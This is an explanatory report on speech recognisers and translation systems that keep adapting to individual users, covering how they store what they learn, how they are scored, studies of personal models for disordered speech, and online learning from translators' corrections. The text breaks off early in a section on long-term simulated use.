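# Speech recognition and machine translation that keep adapting to their users: safety and reliability

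## How speech recognition and translation systems adapt to a person

Speech recognition systems convert spoken language into text, and machine translation systems convert text from one language into another. Modern systems of both kinds are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network on many people's data. This produces a base model, which every user starts with. Many products don't change the base model until the developer releases a new version. Others keep changing after release by learning from one user's voice, corrections, ratings and vocabulary. A user's personal model is the base model together with whatever the product has changed or stored for that user.

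The main argument for personal models is that the base model serves some people badly. In *An Investigation Into On-device Personalization of End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Sim, Zadrazil and Beaufays (2019) tested a Google recogniser trained on 27,500 hours of voice-search recordings. Its error rate was 7.3% on ordinary voice searches and 35.6% on recordings of 20 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that often impairs speech. Adaptation can narrow such gaps, but the adapted system differs from the one the developer tested, and a mistaken correction may change how it behaves later.

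### From sound to text

The Google recogniser follows the usual steps. Every 10 milliseconds, software reduces the microphone signal to 80 numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at different pitches, then joins three successive sets into one input of 240 numbers. An eight-layer network, the encoder, converts the stream of inputs into a representation of the sounds in their context. A smaller network predicts what is likely to follow the characters already written. A third component combines the two results and gives a probability to each of 75 written characters and to a "blank", which means no new character belongs at this point in the audio. The recogniser then searches for the most probable sequence.

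An unusual voice is mainly a problem for the encoder, which holds 82.6% of this model's 117 million weights. Errors on unusual surnames more often come from vocabulary, and developers can address many of them with contextual biasing, which raises the probability of listed words, such as the names in a user's contacts, during recognition.

A speech recogniser returns words whoever is talking. Verifying who is speaking is a separate task, in which a system compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts or rejects a claimed identity. Some recognisers also label the speakers in a conversation, which Microsoft calls speaker tagging or diarization ("who said what"), but telling voices apart does not prove whose they are. A personal speech model therefore does not guarantee that its owner is speaking, and if a colleague dictates under the same profile, their speech may affect the model.

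### From one language to another

A neural translation model first splits the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its encoder computes a list of numbers for each token, taking the other tokens into account. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far.

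A general language model writes in the same step-by-step way, but its developer trained it mainly to continue text of all kinds. A program gets a translation by prompting the model with an instruction and the source sentence. The prompt can also include a few sentence pairs that the user has approved, which change the output's wording without further training. Several of the newest adaptive translation products work this way.

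### How researchers score the output

The standard score for speech recognisers is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with a correct transcript, counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a user dictates "please send the March invoice to Doctor Nguyen before noon" and the recogniser produces "please send the March in voice to Doctor win noon". It has substituted "in" for "invoice" and "win" for "Nguyen", inserted "voice" and deleted "before". Four errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 40%. WER weights every word equally, so losing "before", which changes the deadline, counts the same as losing "the". Papers often report relative reductions, in which a fall from 40% to 30% is a reduction of 25%.

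Translation has no single correct answer, which makes scoring harder. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) measures overlap with a reference translation by a person. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of runs in the machine's output that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), counting no run more often than the reference contains it. It then combines the four shares:

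BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100, and higher is better. A good translation can still score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

TER (translation edit rate) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. An edit is an insertion, a deletion, a substitution or the move of a whole phrase. When the reference is a post-edit (the same machine translation after a person has corrected it), TER roughly tracks the translator's work. *Adaptive Neural Machine Translation*, from the Italian company Translated, emphasises a direct measure of that work, the time a professional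 takes to correct each segment.

### Three places to keep what a system learns

A system keeps what it learns about a user in the model's weights, in a memory stored alongside the model, or in the text or audio supplied with each request.

Changing the weights means fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The training program computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every trainable weight a short step in the direction that reduces the error:

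w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Developers may update all the weights, or they may keep the base model fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning can be slow and require a lot of data. Microsoft generally asks Custom Translator customers for at least 10,000 sentence pairs and allows up to about 48 hours for training.

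A stored memory can adapt a system without changing the model's weights. It may be a word list or a translation memory, which is a store of past source sentences with their approved translations. Microsoft's adaptive custom translation accepts as few as five sentence pairs and prepares them within minutes. For each request, it retrieves the pairs most similar to the new text and passes them to a language model as guidance. DeepL instead uses the stored translation in place of a new one when the source text matches a stored segment by at least 75%. In DeepL's own example, a customer has stored "Hello everyone!" as the English for "Hallo Welt!", and the misspelt "Halloo Welt!" still produces "Hello everyone!". This tolerance helps with typing errors, but it could give a wrong translation when two sentences differ by one important word.

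The lightest option keeps no examples after the request. According to Google Cloud's *Translate text by using adaptive translation*, a customer can send up to five example pairs with the text, and the service uses all of them for that request. The customer can instead store a dataset, which remains until the customer deletes it, and the service picks the five most similar pairs from it for each request.

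Some designs store adaptations in more than one place. Translated's ModernMT system combines a general background model, trained on billions of sentences, with a light foreground model that the system creates on the fly for each translation context. A translator's past corrections can therefore stay in a lasting memory while the weights adapt only for the current job.

Where a system stores what it learns from a user determines how easily anyone can inspect or reverse it. An administrator can find a bad sentence pair in a translation memory and delete it, but fine-tuning spreads the influence of one example over many weights, so there is no entry to look up.

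### The cycle of adaptation

All of these designs go through a similar cycle of use, signal, update, check and next use. For example, Nuance's *About Accuracy Tuning* describes how its desktop dictation program, Dragon, adapts to a user. The user dictates and fixes mistakes, and Dragon saves the audio and the corrections. By default, it starts an update at 3 a.m. if the user has dictated for at least four minutes, made a correction, closed the program and left the computer on. One part of the update adjusts the model of the user's pronunciation with up to 180 minutes of saved speech. Another adds word sequences that the user dictates often. The next session starts from the updated profile.

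The check is the easiest step to leave out. Nuance lists conditions for starting an update, but no test that the updated profile must pass before Dragon uses it. Other companies let a person review corrections before the system learns from them. VoiceInk, a dictation app, offers to save a correction as a permanent replacement and withdraws the offer if the user does not respond within ten seconds. RWS, which sells the translation system Language Weaver, lets an administrator or linguist review the translations that users suggest. These reviews are no substitute for an acceptance test, an automatic check that an updated model must pass before it replaces the current one, because a set of individually sensible corrections can still produce a worse model.

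A system that runs through this cycle modifies itself only in a limited sense. It changes its own parameters or memory under a fixed learning rule that people wrote, and it does not redesign its method of learning. Engineers decide which signals count, which weights can change, how large each step is and when an update begins. Dragon's tuning may even switch a user to a different acoustic model, unless an administrator disables the option, but it follows a procedure that Nuance programmed. The engineers cannot foresee the data, however, and a fixed rule applied to years of one person's speech and edits can lead to behaviour that nobody chose.

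### From enrolment to language models

Every buyer of early dictation software was asked to enrol by reading prepared text aloud. The program then fitted its model of speech sounds to the buyer's voice and saved the result in a user profile. A guide to Dragon NaturallySpeaking 11 (Nuance, 2020) still has separate entries for creating a profile, training it and scheduling its later tuning. Better base models have since made enrolment unnecessary in many products. Microsoft advertises *Dragon Medical One*, its dictation software for clinicians, with the phrase "no voice profile training required".

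Professional translators first got adaptation through translation memories, which store approved sentences for reuse. Commercial versions spread in the 1990s, while the translation engines themselves rarely changed. In *Understanding Adaptive Machine Translation*, ModernMT complains that general-purpose engines are typically updated no more than once a year, so post-editors keep correcting the same errors. The complaint is plausible, although ModernMT was selling an adaptive product.

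Products that learn from corrections appeared during the 2010s. *Adaptive machine translation*, a volunteer-edited page on Machine Translate, dates ModernMT's adaptive feature to 2014, LILT's to 2017, Amazon's to 2020, SYSTRAN's to 2021 and Language Weaver's to 2022. The 2014 date is uncertain because the same page links the practical start of adaptive translation to the rise of neural systems, which reached the market around 2016. In speech recognition, the 2019 study by Sim and colleagues marked a move towards retraining on the user's own phone. They simulated a phone's storage limits and measured training speed and memory use on a Pixel 3. Language models then made it easier to adapt translation by example, and Google Cloud opened its version to general use in February 2024.

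### What current products change

Companies describe adaptation mainly in help pages and marketing, and some are much more specific than others. Among dictation products, Dragon's desktop version is the clearest example of one that changes its model to fit the user, but the description of nightly tuning is for version 15. Nuance's *Dragon Professional 16 Release notes* say that version 16 carries over user profiles and custom words, which can include words Dragon learned from corrections, but do not mention Accuracy Tuning.

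Microsoft, which bought Nuance in 2022, is vaguer about how Dragon Copilot, its current assistant for clinicians, adapts. In *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, the company says that it keeps dictated audio and text for 180 days to support "user-specific adaptation" and that the adaptation data include voice patterns, but it doesn't say whether the adaptation changes weights. Users can add to a memory, which Microsoft's *Add words/phrases to the Dragon Copilot vocabulary* describes as a word list with optional recordings of the user's pronunciation.

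Newer dictation apps offer personal dictionaries. Wispr Flow introduced learning from edits in January 2025. As of October 2026, its *Teach Flow your words with the dictionary* describes an optional setting on Mac and Windows that automatically adds corrected words to the dictionary. The setting skips numbers, web addresses, everyday words and very common names. If a user deletes a learned word on a desktop computer, the app does not automatically relearn it. Wispr Flow does not say on that page whether corrections also train a model. OpenWhispr offers a similar automatic dictionary.

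In translation, LILT makes the clearest claim to change its models' weights. An undated LILT research page says the models are "updating parameters automatically with each sentence translated". This is online learning, in which a model updates after each new example instead of after a large batch. LILT's *Native Multilingual AI Technology, Built for Global Scale* still promises that corrections take effect in the next segment, but doesn't name the mechanism.

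RWS sells two adaptive grades of Language Weaver. According to RWS's *What types of language pairs does Language Weaver offer?*, customers fine-tune the "adaptive" grade on their own translation memories, typically two or three times a year, while the "auto-adaptive" grade also uses user feedback and dictionary terms as training data. This wording suggests that adaptation changes the model's weights in both grades. Yet RWS's *Adaptive machine translation* (2026) distinguishes adaptive translation from fine-tuning and advises buyers to find out which mechanism a system relies on. The article doesn't specify which one the auto-adaptive grade uses.

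Elsewhere, the trend is towards adapting with stored translations rather than changing the model's weights. Translated presents Lara as the successor to ModernMT, and Lara Translate's *Adapt to Translation Memories* says that adaptation happens during translation and that "No model training is required". Customers with enough data can still have a model's weights changed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* record that its translation language model gained fine-tuning with LoRA, a common way of training an adapter, in February 2026.

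Most of these translation services adapt to a customer organisation, so one translator's correction can change the translations their colleagues receive. This seldom happens with a personal dictation profile. The table lists what the companies disclose.

| Product | Learns from | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Professional 15 | Dictation and corrections | Acoustic and language models in the user's profile |
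| Dragon Copilot | Dictation; words the user adds | A vocabulary; Microsoft does not specify whether weights change |
| Wispr Flow | Corrected words | A personal dictionary; no statement about weights |
| VoiceInk | Corrections the user approves | A list of replacements |
| LILT | Each translated sentence | Weights |
| Language Weaver, adaptive | Uploaded translation memories | Weights |
| Language Weaver, auto-adaptive | The same, plus feedback and dictionaries | Probably weights; RWS does not specify |
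| Microsoft Custom Translator | Uploaded sentence pairs | Weights |
| Microsoft adaptive custom translation | Uploaded sentence pairs | A memory |
| Google adaptive translation | Stored or supplied sentence pairs | A memory, or nothing lasting |
| Lara Translate | Translation memories | A memory |
| DeepL | Uploaded translation memories | A memory |

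## Speech recognisers that retrain on a user's voice and corrections

Dragon's nightly tuning adjusts separate models of pronunciation and word order. Retraining a recogniser that is a single neural network changes the network's weights.

### One round of retraining

A round of retraining begins when the user edits the recogniser's first transcript of their speech. *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's software learns from these edits on phones. Each training example holds the audio, the first transcript and the text the user finally kept. Some edits have nothing to do with recognition errors, so a filter removes examples that are unlikely to help. The training program then compares the model's output with the edited text and adjusts some of the model's weights. Once the recogniser loads the new weights, it uses them to transcribe later speech.

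Another Google study, *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021), ran a version of this round on a single phone. The user reads five short phrases and corrects the transcripts. The phone trains on the five examples four times and saves the changed weights, and then no longer needs the recordings. The updated model transcribes the next five phrases, so the user has fewer mistakes to fix as training goes on. When one deaf speaker tried the procedure on a Pixel 3, each round took four to five minutes, all ten rounds took less than an hour, and transcript accuracy rose from 48% to 63%. The procedure always keeps the weights from the last round, because 50 phrases are too few to set some aside for an acceptance test.

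### Which layers to train

Phones have little memory to spare for training. Training works backwards from the output and has to store intermediate results for every layer it passes through, so it uses less memory if only the layers nearest the output can change. Zhou and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained only the parts that predict the text and combine it with the sound, which hold 40 million of the model's 150 million weights. Earlier research had found that training these parts gives most of the possible improvement on new words.

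Training a model's top layers works better for new vocabulary than for unusual voices. In *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*, Tomanek and MacDonald (2021) got the best results for speakers with speech disorders by training the bottom five of eight encoder layers and freezing everything above them. The freezing also limited overfitting, in which a model fits its few training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The phone version trained only three encoder layers to save memory, and its median word error rate was 14% higher than with five.

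### What personal models achieve for disordered speech

Some of the best evidence for personal models comes from Project Euphonia, which Google introduced in 2019 to improve recognition of disordered speech. Participants record prompted phrases at home, such as "Turn on the TV". By February 2025 the project had more than 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 speakers (Martin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025, *Project Euphonia*) and had begun collecting speech in Spanish, French, Japanese and Hindi.

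Tomanek and MacDonald reported on personal models for about 430 of the speakers, who had each made at least 300 recordings. They tested each model on phrases not in its training data. For people with severely impaired speech, the median WER on short home-automation phrases fell from around 89% to 13%. Three speech professionals also transcribed 30 recordings from each speaker, and on average they made more errors than the personal models.

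A few minutes of recordings are enough to adapt a recogniser to many speakers. Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, trained models for 195 people and set a target word error rate for controlling a home by voice. The models reached the target for 63% of speakers with three to four minutes of speech, and for 79% with 18 to 20 minutes.

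Better base models have since reduced the need for personal ones. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) describes adding about 1,000 hours of disordered speech to the training data of a large Google recogniser. Its word error rate on such speech fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, with no loss on ordinary speech. Personal models still did best, at 11.3%, despite having about 140 million weights to the shared model's two billion. The researchers suggest that the shared model may be good enough for many people with mild speech disorders, while people with severe disorders or specialised vocabulary may still need their own.

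The most recent studies mostly follow single speakers and start from Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recogniser. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports on a German speaker with dysarthria, a disorder in which poor control of the speech muscles distorts speech. Whisper's initial word error rate was 128.4%; the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of the speaker's recordings reduced it to 15.8%, and 22.5 hours to 10.7%.

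The speaker then used a personal model in a phone app and sent back corrected transcripts, which added 8.8 hours of examples. A model trained on these and about 90 hours of read speech had a WER of 9.7% on read speech. A model trained on the read speech alone had a WER of 7.8% on the everyday speech from the app. The true rate for everyday speech may be higher, since the speaker produced the reference transcripts by editing the app's output and may have missed some errors.

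Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built his own speech recogniser by recording 765 sentences in Portuguese and training an adapter for Whisper on a desktop computer (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). On 100 new sentences that Fernando Lobo wrote, the WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado now uses the model with a phone app that speaks the recognised words aloud, for example to order coffee. An adapter may not suit everyone. For the German speaker, Huber and colleagues found that adapters did 15% to 39% worse than fine-tuning all the weights on the same data.

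Very severe speech disorders remain difficult for these systems. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Whisper to a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Adaptation with about 27 hours of the teenager's speech halved the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. On 25 short, isolated recordings, the adapted model's error rate was still 56.5%. Strangers could understand almost nothing in these recordings, and four of the speaker's assistants had an average error rate of 70.8%. The best of the four, a co-author who had prepared the data, did better than the model, with an error rate of 42.3%. The speaker still considers the system useful.

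### Test phrases and real conversations

Tests on familiar sentences can exaggerate these benefits. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned one shared model on many people's impaired speech. For speakers who were not in the training data, the character error rate was 2.58% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.42% on new sentences. Part of this gap arose because the familiar sentences were often short commands. Having the speaker in the training data made less difference, as the rate for known speakers reading new sentences was 5.02%.

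A result from Samsung has the same problem. Peso Parada, Fontalis and colleagues (2025), in *persoDA*, adapted a recogniser to 18 speakers and tested it on recordings of them that the test's creators had replayed in noisy, echoing rooms. The WER on these recordings fell from 18.2% to 3.0%, while the WER on a general test rose from 4.1% to 4.7%. But the training data in this main experiment contained clean recordings of the same sentences as the noisy test, so some of the improvement may come from familiar wording.

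Personal models can do much worse in conversation than their tests suggest. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024) reports on three people with ALS who used Project Relate, Google's app for personal speech models. The app tests each model on generic phrases and forecasts its word error rate. For Elsbeth (a pseudonym), it forecast less than 15%, but Cave measured 30.6% to 34.5% when she talked with her partner. For the other two, Pam and Bob, it forecast 15% to 35%, and the measured rates ranged from 33.6% to 53.2%.

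Pam recorded 50 names as extra training for the app, which reduced how often its captions lost the meaning of her utterances containing those names from 70% to 24%. She still blamed her own speech for some of the app's errors, and Cave considers this self-blame a risk to users' well-being.

### When the voice changes

A personal model can also become outdated. In *An Analysis of Degenerating Speech Due to Progressive Dysarthria on ASR Performance*, Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues (2022) studied four people with ALS whose speech declined over roughly 6 to 14 months. They trained a personal model for each on the earliest recordings and tested it on later ones. All four models made more errors as the speech became more impaired. For one person, the personal model did almost as badly as the base model, and a shared model trained on other people's disordered speech did slightly better.

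Only two of the speakers had enough recordings to test retraining. The researchers kept the number of training phrases at 400 for one speaker and 100 for the other, and replaced half of the early recordings with recent ones. At the most severe stage, this reduced the WER by an estimated 14 to 32 percentage points for the first speaker and 10 to 15 for the second. Using the same number of phrases but only recent recordings worked better. Even then, error rates remained high, so retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

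Freezing a personal model protects the user from bad updates, but the model may stop matching the user's voice as that voice changes. Tomanek and colleagues recommend that people with progressive disorders keep recording their speech and retraining their models. They found no benefit in collecting extra recordings early on for later use.

Users may not be warned when a recogniser becomes less accurate for them. In Cave's study, Bob's speech declined until listeners could make out only occasional words. His word error rate in conversation rose from 33.6% in the first session to 42.5% in the last, and the share of captions that preserved his meaning fell from 50% to 27%. The app's forecast of his error rate stayed at 15% to 35% throughout.

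### Learning from many users' corrections

Repeatedly recording phrases is tiring, particularly for people who are ill. Corrections made during ordinary dictation take no extra effort, but they are less reliable as training data. Zhou and colleagues tested training on such corrections in Google's production system. They wanted to train the base model to recognise words that had come into use since its original training, so the updates would reach all users.

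They used federated learning, which trains a common model from updates computed on users' devices, without collecting the raw data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a group of phones. Each phone calculates from its own examples how the weights should change and sends back only that gradient. The server then combines the gradients and updates the weights. In the simplest version, with K phones, the update is:

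w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

This is the ordinary fine-tuning step, except that it uses the average of the phones' gradients, g₁ to g_K, instead of a single gradient. The server sends out the new weights and the next round begins. The recordings and transcripts stay on the phones, which protects privacy but also prevents engineers from reading the edits to check whether they make sense.

Training on every user-edited example quickly made the model much worse. The researchers attribute this to the many edits that revise the wording rather than correct the recogniser's mistakes. For example, someone might dictate "let's meet at five" and then change "five" to "six". The first transcript was right, but training on the edit would push the model towards writing "six" when someone says "five". This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not inspect the edits to confirm it.

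The researchers then compiled a list of 241 fresh words from news, technology and popular culture, such as "mbappe" and "sumeru". The phones trained only on edited examples that contained at least one of these words, because the recogniser had probably got those words wrong. This stabilised the model. The word error rate (WER) on the listed words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%, but overall WER rose from 4.4% to 4.6%. The rise is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new examples.

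To undo the loss, the researchers averaged the new weights with the original ones, a technique called checkpoint averaging. It can be written as:

w_avg = (1 − λ) × w_original + λ × w_new

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change to keep. In the static version, the server uses an averaged copy of the weights but continues training from the unaveraged ones. This restored the overall WER to 4.4% and kept the target-word WER at 16.1%. In the dynamic version, each new round of training starts from the averaged weights. The overall WER was again 4.4%, but the target-word WER was 16.6%, so the model had learned less.

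In a later experiment, averaging alone did not stop the overall word error rate (WER) from rising. The researchers first refreshed the base model with more relevant data, which lowered its overall WER to 3.5%, but federated training on corrections then raised it to 4.4%. Training on the original data on the server at the same time brought the overall WER back to 3.5% and still reduced the target-word WER from 16.6% to 16.1%.

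Simulations on Google's servers show the conflict between learning and forgetting more clearly. They used existing recordings that contained rare words, with no user edits. The joint layer in the table combines the predictions from sound and text.

| Weights trained | Training examples | WER, medium-length speech | WER, short speech | WER, rare-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.7% | 6.3% | 45.5% |
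| All | Rare words | 7.8% | 9.3% | 31.4% |
| All | Rare words and general speech | 4.4% | 6.2% | 35.1% |
| Joint layer | Rare words | 6.4% | 8.4% | 38.1% |
| Joint layer | Rare words and general speech | 3.8% | 6.3% | 40.6% |

Training all the weights only on rare words improved recognition of those words the most, but more than doubled the errors on medium-length speech. Training only the joint layer and mixing in general speech almost eliminated this increase in errors, but made the improvement on rare words about two thirds smaller.

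The production study tested target words on synthesised speech, so the fall in WER from 17.5% to 16.1% may not match what users experienced. The method also needs many examples of each word. It fixed all the errors for most words that appeared at least 100 times in training, but only about half of the listed words had appeared at all after 300 rounds. When the researchers used a smaller set of phones, which had only common words from the list, the target-word WER fell further, to 15.8%.

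### Corrections that choose what to record

Another way to handle unreliable edits is to use them only to decide what the user should record. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) introduced a captioning system that does this for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. A hearing partner corrects mistakes in the live captions while the speaker talks. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a short clause around each corrected word. If the partner changed "fok" to "fork", it might write "She picked up the fork from the table." The speaker records the clauses, and the system fine-tunes a small version of Whisper on the recordings.

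This design greatly reduces the problem that Google faced, because the text exists before the recording and the two will match unless the speaker misreads it. A mistaken correction may waste a recording, but it doesn't attach the wrong words to the speaker's voice. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) describes a version in which the speaker can also reject or change a partner's correction and skip any clause.

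The 2025 pilot involved one pair of people. The speaker read the same news text repeatedly, and the WER fell from 53% to 27% after several rounds of training. The 2026 study was a better test, with 12 speakers, six hearing partners and a different script in each of five rounds. The median WER fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and all 12 speakers had a lower WER in the last round than in the first. The improvement was smaller than in the pilot, and about a third of the words were still wrong. The speakers were also reading aloud, and read speech is easier to caption than spontaneous conversation.

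The speakers recorded a median of about four and a half minutes of audio, not counting the time they spent reviewing and re-recording clauses. Their partners corrected or flagged an average of 72 captions per session. Both groups found the work demanding. Several participants said they would do it for important meetings but were less willing to in casual conversation. Some speakers worried that a partner's correction could distort what they had meant.

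Each update trains the speaker's latest model on only the newest recordings, and the updated model goes straight into use in the next round. Some speakers' error rates rose between rounds before falling again. The scripts differed between rounds, so these rises do not prove that any update did harm, but Wu and Jain describe no test that would have stopped a harmful update from being used.

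## Translation systems that learn from each corrected sentence

Professional translators often correct machine translations as part of their job, so an adaptive system can collect training examples without giving them extra work. These corrections are also safer to learn from than the dictation edits in Google's study, because a translation reworded purely for style is normally still a correct translation of the source, while reworded dictation no longer matches the audio.

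### Updating after every sentence

Peris and Casacuberta (2018), in *Online Learning for Effort Reduction in Interactive Neural Machine Translation*, divide online learning into four stages. The system receives an example, makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and uses that answer to adapt. In post-editing, the example is a source sentence x and the correct answer is the translator's post-edit y. Once the translator confirms y, the training program calculates how much probability the current weights w give it, and turns this into an error:

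L(w) = −log p(y | x, w)

The error, L(w), is larger when the model gave the post-edit a lower probability. The program then takes one or two ordinary fine-tuning steps, w ← w − η∇L(w), on this single sentence pair. Each step makes the post-edit y more probable as a translation of the source sentence x, and the model translates the next sentence with the new weights. The training target is the whole post-edit, including any mistakes the translator missed.

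The updates can be fast. In *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019), Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues ran a small translation network on an ordinary server processor. The network took an average of 0.23 seconds to translate a sentence and 0.45 seconds to learn from the correction.

*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) gives an example from the abstract of a patent for a "miniaturized image recorder". The static engine, which never updates, translated "image recorder" into German as "Bildaufzeichner" in one sentence and as "Bildaufnahmeer", which is not a word, in the next. A student corrected the term to "Bildaufnahmeapparat", and the adaptive engine used this word in the rest of the abstract. But it still mistranslated "endoscope" as "Impedanz" (electrical impedance),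 as the static engine had.

### How fast to learn

The learning rate η determines how far one correction moves the weights. A model with a single number, m, shows what is at stake. Suppose each correction supplies a value x, and the error is half the squared distance between them, (m − x)²/2. The gradient is m − x, so a step with learning rate a gives:

m ← m − a(m − x) = (1 − a)m + ax

The estimate is a running average in which the newest correction has weight a, and a correction made k updates ago has weight a(1 − a)^k.

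| Learning rate a | Weight of the newest correction | Weight of a correction made ten updates ago | Identical corrections needed to move m at least halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.5% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.9% | 69 |

With a = 0.5, one correction moves the estimate halfway to the new value, but almost none of that effect remains ten updates later. With a = 0.01, the effect lasts much longer, but one correction moves the estimate only 1% of the way, so a translator would have to fix the same term dozens of times to see much difference. No single value of a gives both a quick response and a lasting effect.

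A neural network is more complicated, because each sentence mainly changes the weights that affect its own translation. A correction may last through a hundred unrelated sentences and then disappear after one that relies on the same weights. The learning rates are not comparable either, so a rate of 0.05 in a network does not mean that a correction counts for 5%. The conflict is still the same, and a high rate also risks damaging translations unrelated to the correction.

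### Trials with translators

Karimova and colleagues describe their study at Heidelberg University as the first in which people, rather than simulated users, corrected a neural translation system that learned as they worked. Twenty-nine translation students post-edited English-to-German machine translations of patent titles and abstracts. For each of the 2,209 sentences, one student corrected the static engine's output and another corrected the adaptive engine's. The analysis accounted for differences between students, between sentences and between the five days of the experiment.

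The adaptive engine reduced the students' editing. hTER, which is TER measured against a post-edit of the system's own output, fell by about 5 points from 35.5. The number of keystrokes and mouse clicks per sentence fell by about 12 from 73, and the students rated the raw translations 6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The improvement was much smaller when Karimova and colleagues compared the output with the professional translations in the granted patents. TER fell by about 1 point from 56.3, and BLEU rose by 1.8 from 20.8. The patent translators had never seen the engine's output and often chose different wording, so a large change was unlikely. Even so, part of the 5-point gain may have come from adapting to the students' preferences rather than from translating better in general.

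Adaptation did not make the students reliably faster either. It saved an estimated 30 milliseconds per character, or 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. Practice helped far more, as students were about 236 milliseconds per character faster on the fifth day than on the first.

Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT*, tested six professional translators on two 150-sentence English documents about medical equipment. Each translator post-edited one document into Spanish with a static engine and the other with an adaptive engine. All the adaptive engines started from the same weights and took two gradient steps after each post-edit, with a learning rate of 0.05. The average hTER was 39.5 with the static engine and 32.8 with the adaptive one on the first document, and 36.2 and 34.3 on the second. Both differences were statistically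 significant, but different translators used the two engines on each document, and some translators edit more heavily than others.

Much of the improvement came from recurring terms. In one example, the static engine left the English acronym in "QSE Number" unchanged, while the adaptive engine produced "Número de ESC", which matched the post-edit. Two other translators rated 600 of the finished sentences without knowing which engine had produced the drafts. The ratings were similar for both engines, and slightly higher for the adaptive one on the first document, so less editing did not make the translations worse.

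The effect on speed is harder to judge. Everyone worked on the two documents in the same order, so three people used the adaptive engine first and three used it after practising with the static one.

| Translator | Experience | Engine used first | Seconds per sentence, static | Seconds per sentence, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | Static | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 5 years | Static | 38.0 | 27.0 |
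| 5 | 1 year | Static | 80.2 | 46.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | Adaptive | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 1 month | Adaptive | 37.5 | 47.4 |
| 6 | 22 years | Adaptive | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Translator 4 was about ten seconds slower per sentence with the adaptive engine. Domingo and colleagues plausibly attribute this to inexperience and the order of the tasks. But translators 1, 3 and 5 used the adaptive engine second, so they may have been faster with it partly because they had already practised. These three saved an average of about 16 seconds per sentence, while the three who used it first lost an average of about 2. The two groups also used it on different documents, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Together with the Heidelberg results, this is good evidence that adaptation reduces editing but weak evidence that it saves time.

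### Invented and forgotten words

The translators in the 2020 study complained that the adaptive engine sometimes produced words that do not exist in Spanish. Engines like this one build rare words from smaller pieces and can join them wrongly. The static engine also invented words, so the complaint does not by itself show that online learning had damaged the adaptive engine. The researchers list the translators' own example, "absolvido", among the static engine's errors.

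The static engine invented three words in the first document and eight in the second. The three adaptive engines used on the first document invented five, five and four, and those used on the second invented six, 17 and 14. Adaptation therefore seems to have made the problem somewhat worse, mainly for two translators. However, a separate table of averages gives the static engine five invented words in the first document instead of three, and with that figure the adaptive engines did slightly better on that document. Invented words made up only 0.2% to 0.8% of each engine's output.

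Some of the words that the adaptive engines invented were close to the right word. One engine produced "válvulos", a nonexistent masculine form of "válvulas" (valves). The researchers suspect that such near misses are harder for translators to deal with, but did not test this. At the same point in the document, another translator's engine correctly produced "válvulas" and a third produced "respiración" (breathing). The three engines had started with identical weights and translated the same document, so their differences came only from the translators' edits. Testing one translator's engine would not have revealed the error in another's.

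The translators also said that the engine had "forgotten" some specialist terms and translated them wrongly. A high learning rate could cause this, but the researchers did not count the cases or trace them to particular updates. Both documents were also short, so even good results on them would not show how the engine would behave after months of corrections.

### After thousands of corrections

Etchegoyhen, Ponce and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning over Time in Adaptive Neural Machine Translation*, simulated a much longer period of use. They trained an English–Spanish base model on general text, then updated it after each sentence of either TED talks or news commentary, up to 100,000 times. A translator working at 38 seconds per sentence, a typical pace in the 2020 study, would need more than 1,000 hours to make that many corrections.

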